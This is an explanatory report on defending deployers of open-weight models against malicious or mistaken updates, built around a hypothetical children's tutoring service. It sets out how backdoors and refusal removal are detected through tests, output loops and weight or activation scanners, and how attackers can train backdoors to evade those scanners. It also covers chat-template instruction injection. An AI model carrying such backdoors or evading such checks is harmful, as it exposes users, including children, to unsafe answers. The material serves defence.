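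The company doesn't need to know the publisher's motive to reject the September version, because a child who asks about overdosing faces the same danger whether the change was a mistake or an attack. Motive matters more if the company is considering repairing the model. Han and Takahashi built a small patch from a chat-trained Llama model's refusals that raised the variants' safety by about 8.5 points on average. They don't claim that the patch would withstand an attacker who had planned for it, so it makes more sense for a mistake than for a suspected attack.

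### What random tests miss

All these comparisons depend on the fault appearing in the answers. If a backdoor responds to a fraction r of inputs, the chance that n random tests will meet it at least once is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a backdoor responds to one input in 100,000, 10,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of triggering it at least once. The company would need about 300,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%, and someone would still have to recognise the bad answer.

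Even that assumes the trigger appears in ordinary inputs at a steady rate. An attacker can choose an odd phrase that no child would type and no tester would think of, and then no number of ordinary questions will activate the unsafe behavior.

Letting the model produce its own text doesn't help much in finding a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) collected 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only one output was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor if used as a prompt.

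*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports somewhat more success from feeding each answer back to the model as the next input. Across six backdoored models, this exposed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated one prompt. On clean models, it gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. If rounds were independent and every model matched the average, about 137 rounds would give a 95% chance of finding the trigger in a backdoored model and a 21% chance of a false alarm on a clean one. The actual rates varied between models, and both false alarms came from the same clean model.

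### Scanners that look inside the model

Because anyone can open an open-weight model's files, a deployer can also look for traces of a backdoor inside the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three such traces:

- A backdoored model pays unusual attention to its trigger, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
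- It tends to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- It often responds to part of the trigger or a damaged copy, so the scanner need not find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these traces. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the three traces.

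Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted starting model's weights from the suspect model's and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference responds to it. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes some tokens stand out, so the method compares each score with those from about five clean fine-tunes of the same starting model. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

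The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. An early version also flagged two of six clean models, but adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes reduced that to none. With only six clean models, a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still pass all six about one time in 20. Khilar also built backdoors designed to avoid the method, and some escaped it completely while working as well as before. The experiments used small models. A tutoring company would also struggle to find five clean fine-tunes of the right starting model.

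In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) also compare weights, but to monitor a model while people use it. Their program finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, learns the range over which normal requests activate them, and flags any request outside that range. It detects a trigger when someone uses it, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. The program caught 93% to 100% of triggered answers and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. On models trained to forget certain subjects, detection ranged from 36% to 95%, so a broad change such as the loss of refusals may be harder to flag than a single trigger.

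*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that classed four of five backdoored models as backdoored. The scanner marked the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. Since no model in the test received a clean result, the scanner is little use for deciding which models to accept.

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one update in 10,000 contains a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored updates while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be real. An alarm is a reason to investigate the model, but passing the scan is only weak evidence that a model is clean. The tutoring company is mainly worried that an update will make the model stop refusing requests it should refuse, so a scanner is a lower priority than the paired tests.

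### Releasing to a small share of users

If the September version passes, the company can first run it on copies of real requests without showing anyone the answers. This reveals problems that a prepared test misses, such as slow replies or garbled tables. Because the requests come from children, the company has to handle the copies as carefully as the originals.

It can then give the new version to a small group. If the service has 50,000 conversations a day and 2% of them use the new version, a serious fault on the first day would affect at most 1,000 conversations. Each child should stay on one version, and the records should show which revision produced each answer, so that a parent's complaint can be traced to a model.

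Releasing the new version to a small group of users can't replace the refusal tests. If the group has about 1,000 conversations a day and one in 500 contains a dangerous request, the model will receive about two such requests a day. A fall in refusals from 95% to 85% would then cause roughly one extra unsafe answer every five days, which staff could easily mistake for an isolated error.

The company should decide before the release what would make it switch back to the March version, such as one confirmed unsafe answer about self-harm. Keeping that version loaded on a few servers makes the switch quick, and a rehearsal would show whether the switch works.

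### Filters outside the model

Tests can miss a fault, so a service for children also needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's weights. An input filter checks the child's message before the model reads it, and an output filter checks the answer before the child sees it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that people who download a model can trivially disable such safeguards. This is a serious weakness when the person running the model wants harmful output, but the tutoring company doesn't want it. If the company runs the filters itself, a malicious publisher can't switch them off by changing the model.

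Suppose an output filter blocks 90% of unsafe answers. The March model answers 5% of harmful requests, so 0.5% of those requests get an unsafe answer past the filter. If an update raises the model's rate to 80%, about the average for the modified models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, that share rises to 8%. Children would see 16 times as many unsafe answers as before, but a tenth as many as they would without a filter. The number of blocked answers would also jump, from 4.5 to 72 for every 100 harmful requests, which could alert the company within hours if someone was watching the count. These figures assume that the filter works equally well on both models' answers, but it may catch a smaller share of the unsafe answers from a model without refusals.

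Fogel and colleagues point out that a filter on the user's message can't detect instructions that a chat template adds afterwards. An output filter can still catch the result if the answer looks harmful, but neither filter is likely to flag a fluent wrong answer in a history lesson.

The company can also write its own chat template instead of accepting the publisher's. Fogel reports that a template that clearly separated users' text from instructions, combined with a safety instruction, improved refusals of manipulative requests by an average of 12.5% across seven models without making them worse at harmless requests. This approach still depends on the model following the safety instruction, and a model trained to comply with everything may not follow it.

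Many filters are also open-weight models, so the company should pin the filter's revision and test its updates the same way. It should also choose a filter from a different publisher, so that one stolen account can't weaken both the tutor and its filter.

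## What hubs and publishers can do, and what to do after a bad update

The tutoring company can pin, test and filter its own model, but it can't stop a publisher from changing the files under a familiar name, or a stranger from registering the name of a deleted account. Only the hub can prevent some of these attacks, and careful publishers can make others harder. The company also needs a plan for when a bad update gets through.

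### What a hub could change

A hub could offer unchangeable releases. Once a publisher had released "v1.0", the hub would refuse to attach that name to any other files. The hub would still need to be able to withdraw a dangerous release. Unchangeable releases would do little for people who load "main" unless the download library also stopped fetching the newest version by default.

The hub already stores a hash for every file, so it can detect when the weights change. It could show the date of the last change at the top of the model's page, and the library could require confirmation before loading the new files. People soon ignore frequent warnings, so the hub should limit them to changes in files that affect the model's behaviour, including the chat template and tokenizer but not the model card.

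A hub could wait several days before moving "main" to a new revision, while still letting anyone request that revision immediately. Hugging Face most likely disabled Mir2k's models within two days of the template change, so a three-day wait would have kept the new templates from everyone who loaded "main". The wait would have worked because someone happened to scan the whole hub that week. To catch an update that only removed a model's refusals, someone would have had to test the updated model during the wait.

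The hub could also retire the name of any deleted or renamed account so that nobody else could register it. GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, is stricter about one kind of renamed project than Hugging Face is about renamed models. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* explains that the site does not redirect requests for a renamed "action", a reusable script that runs in other people's automated builds. The build fails with an error instead, which is annoying but lets people know that something has changed.

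Finally, the hub could show downloads, likes and test results for each revision as well as for the model as a whole. If the tutoring model had 80,000 downloads, its page might show that all were of the March version and none were of September's.

### What Hugging Face offers

The table compares these measures with Hugging Face's documentation and changelog. "Not listed" is weak evidence that a feature doesn't exist, because the documentation's index and the recent changelog entries are only summaries.

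| Measure | Hugging Face in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unchangeable releases | Not listed |
| Notices when weights change | General notifications and webhooks (automatic messages to other programs), but no separate alert for weights |
| Waiting periods | Not listed |
| Retired names | Not listed |
| Account protection | Two-factor login and passkeys, with extra controls for paying organisations |
| Scans on every revision | Yes, for malware |
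| Trust signals for each revision | Scan results and "Verified" badges apply to files or commits, while likes apply to the whole repository |

Owners keep a lot of control over what they have published. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* shows them how to delete or rename a repository and manage its tags.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file at each commit and warns users if it finds an unsafe one. A scan can take a few minutes, and a file without a result may still be waiting for its scan or may have caused an error. A server that restarts just after a commit could load the file before the scan finishes. The warning also appears on a web page, which nobody is watching when a server loads the file.

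Account protection has improved more than the rules for releases. Hugging Face's *Changelog* describes passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint, face or security key instead of a password. Organisations can require two-factor login for all members, but Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists this control only for the paid Team and Enterprise plans. Organisations can also limit what each member may change. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* recommends this so that one hijacked account can't affect the whole organisation.

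Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, so Nvidia does not yet control the hub's rules. Nvidia already signs the models in its own catalogue and could bring that practice to Hugging Face later.

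### What publishers can do

An honest publisher mainly needs to make sure one stolen password isn't enough to release a model. Signing models with a different login from the upload login helps if deployers check the signature.

Publishers can also stop storing upload tokens. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced in June that automated build systems such as GitHub's can publish models without a stored secret. The build system instead confirms to the hub which automated process is making the request. In the same month, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced service accounts, which give an Enterprise organisation's automated processes their own identity and only the permissions they need.

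This leaves the automated process itself as a target. PyPI's *Security model* warns that a weakness in the process can be as bad as a stolen password. A second person's approval reduces that danger. PyPI's *Introducing Trusted Publishers* (2023) describes how Python developers can make each release wait for a chosen colleague to approve it on GitHub. A model publisher could set up something similar:

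1. One developer proposes the new weights.
2. The build system runs the safety tests and saves the results with the files' digests.
3. A second developer reads the results and approves the release.
4. The build system uploads exactly those files.

The approval is useful only if nobody can upload files another way, for example with an old personal token.

The release should come with a change note specific enough to check. For the September update, it might read: "We retrained the model on 40,000 new answers from the same teacher. The chat template is unchanged. The model refused 281 of 300 harmful requests (285 in March) and 12 of 300 harmless ones (9 in March)." A dishonest publisher could invent those numbers, but the tutoring company could repeat the tests. If it found that the new version refused only 60 of the 300 harmful requests, it would have strong grounds for a complaint.

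### The case against stricter rules

Many publishers are volunteers, and someone who works alone has no colleague to approve a release. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, describes publishing without stored secrets as a one-time setup for each Rust package. This is little work for one package, but a similar setup for each model would add noticeable work for a volunteer who converts thousands of them.

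A hub could apply the stricter rules only to popular models. On Hugging Face, this would affect only about 44,000 repositories, the 1.5% that account for almost all downloads. Attackers who faked their download counts would also become subject to the stricter rules, although a patient attacker could keep a model just below the threshold.

Waiting periods delay repairs as well as attacks. If the March model gave dangerous answers about overdosing, the wait would leave the fault in place for another seven days. The hub could make an exception for urgent fixes, but attackers would then call their updates urgent. The xz-utils attacker also rushed out a disguised fix. Someone outside the publisher would need to check each exception, and the hub would have to pay for that work or find volunteers.

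Stricter rules also give the hub more power over what other people can publish, and its decisions can be hard to predict. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In October the company removed a model advertised for "offensive cyber", but similar models stayed online, including others from the same account, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently. The planned sale adds to the concern about power. According to NDTV, US Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

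These objections are weakest against retired names and notices of changed files, because neither requires the hub to judge whether a model is safe. They are stronger against long waiting periods and safety ratings.

### Responding to a bad update

Suppose the tutoring company had never pinned its model, and a parent's complaint leads it to discover that the September weights no longer refuse dangerous requests. It should respond in this order:

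1. **Stop loading the update.** The company should block its servers from the hub before restarting anything, because a restart would fetch the same bad files from "main". It should also save one copy of them, with their commit hash and digests, on a separate machine as evidence.
2. **Return to the approved revision.** This includes the old template, settings and filter as well as the weights. If the company has no private copy, the March files may still be in a server's download cache. If it can't find a version it trusts, it should switch the tutor off. If the update ran code, the company also has to rebuild the affected machines and replace their passwords, since restoring the weights won't remove malware.
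3. **Find every copy and derivative.** Copies may be in caches, backups, test machines and developers' laptops. Matching digests will find the exact ones. For quantised and fine-tuned versions, the company has to search its records and perhaps use parentage tests. It should also look for models trained on the bad model's answers.
4. **Review the answers from the exposure period.** Staff should start with conversations about self-harm, drugs and sexual abuse, where a bad answer could still be putting a child in danger.
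5. **Tell users.** A person should contact the families of children who received dangerous answers, without waiting for the full review. The company should then tell everyone else which dates it affected and what has changed.
6. **Report it.** The hub needs the repository's name, the commit hash, the digests and examples of the old and new answers. The company should contact the publisher outside the hub, since a thief may be reading the account's messages. It should also warn anyone who has converted the model, and bring in the police or the national cybersecurity agency if there was malware or theft.

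The review is much easier if the records show which revision produced each answer. Suppose a company handles 50,000 conversations a day, and each morning a quarter of the servers still running the old version restart and load the bad one. The bad version would handle about 12,500 conversations on the first day and 21,900 on the second. If one conversation in 500 contains a dangerous request, about 69 of those 34,400 conversations would contain one. If the bad version answers 80% of such requests, it would give about 55 unsafe answers, compared with three or four from the March version. Without the revision records, staff would have to search all 100,000 conversations from the two days to find them.

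### Why a takedown is not a recall

When a hub removes an open-weight model, it stops new downloads from that address but can't delete the files people already have. By contrast, a company that rents out a model over the internet can withdraw it by switching it off. Some machines with the downloaded files may never contact the hub again. Others may fail to reach the repository and load the bad version from their cache.

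Mirrors and conversions are also outside the original repository. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* explains how users can duplicate a model into their own account. Duplication is nearly instant, so copies can spread before a takedown, and they keep the model's name by default. After the hub disabled timdedid's models, an identical file remained in Ollama's library.

The hub could search its own storage for identical copies of a bad model's files, but finding converted copies would take more work. Since May 2026, Hugging Face has let users filter for every quantised or fine-tuned model on the hub. Records that mark a model as quantised or fine-tuned can help the hub look for descendants of a bad model, but many publishers leave them blank.

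Besides removing the page, a hub could leave a warning at the old address, contact logged-in users who downloaded the bad revision, and publish that revision's digests in a list that the download library checks before loading anything from the cache. This would not reach people who downloaded anonymously or use other software.

The company's report to the hub should say that the publisher replaced a model advertised as safe with an unsafe one without telling anyone. A complaint that the model "doesn't refuse" is weaker and may not get it removed, because Hugging Face hosts thousands of openly uncensored models.

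### What the law requires

EU law covers parts of this problem. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give people a way to report illegal content. This helps with malware, but a model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests may not be illegal. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, though it exempts many freely licensed open models from much of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. The General Data Protection Regulation requires deployers to report serious breaches of personal data to a regulator. That would normally include a theft of children's conversations, but usually not an unsafe answer alone. None of these provisions requires a hub to announce that a model's weights have changed.

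US federal action has focused on Chinese models. A Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, concerns Chinese companies copying American models rather than malicious updates.

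In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its 12 nonbinding recommendations include barring the models from federal systems and contract work, and creating an AI bill of materials. The bill of materials would most help a company find every copy of a bad model, wherever the model came from. Barring Chinese models would not stop an attacker who stole an American publisher's account.

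Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, read the report as warning that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) give that timescale for embedded foreign technology, such as Huawei and ZTE network equipment, and argue only that AI is following the same pattern. They say that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work", and that tracing them is far harder than locating equipment.

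A company that has built its own model on someone else's could plausibly need months to replace the base, because it would have to repeat much of the training and testing. The company behind the programming tool Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The tutoring company could go back to its March version in an afternoon, but moving to another publisher's model would take longer.

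The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and argues that the problem applies to any AI system. Uren notes that DoorDash, one of the companies in the investigation, already checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats and treats the models' output as untrusted. Those precautions would help against a malicious update from any country.

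An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that the US Commerce Department require model hubs to document where models come from and scan for known signs of poisoning. It also urges Congress to extend software liability law to the distribution of AI models, but leaves open how much responsibility hubs should bear. Better records would help deployers investigate an update, but the scans would probably miss an update that removes a model's refusals, as today's malware scans do.
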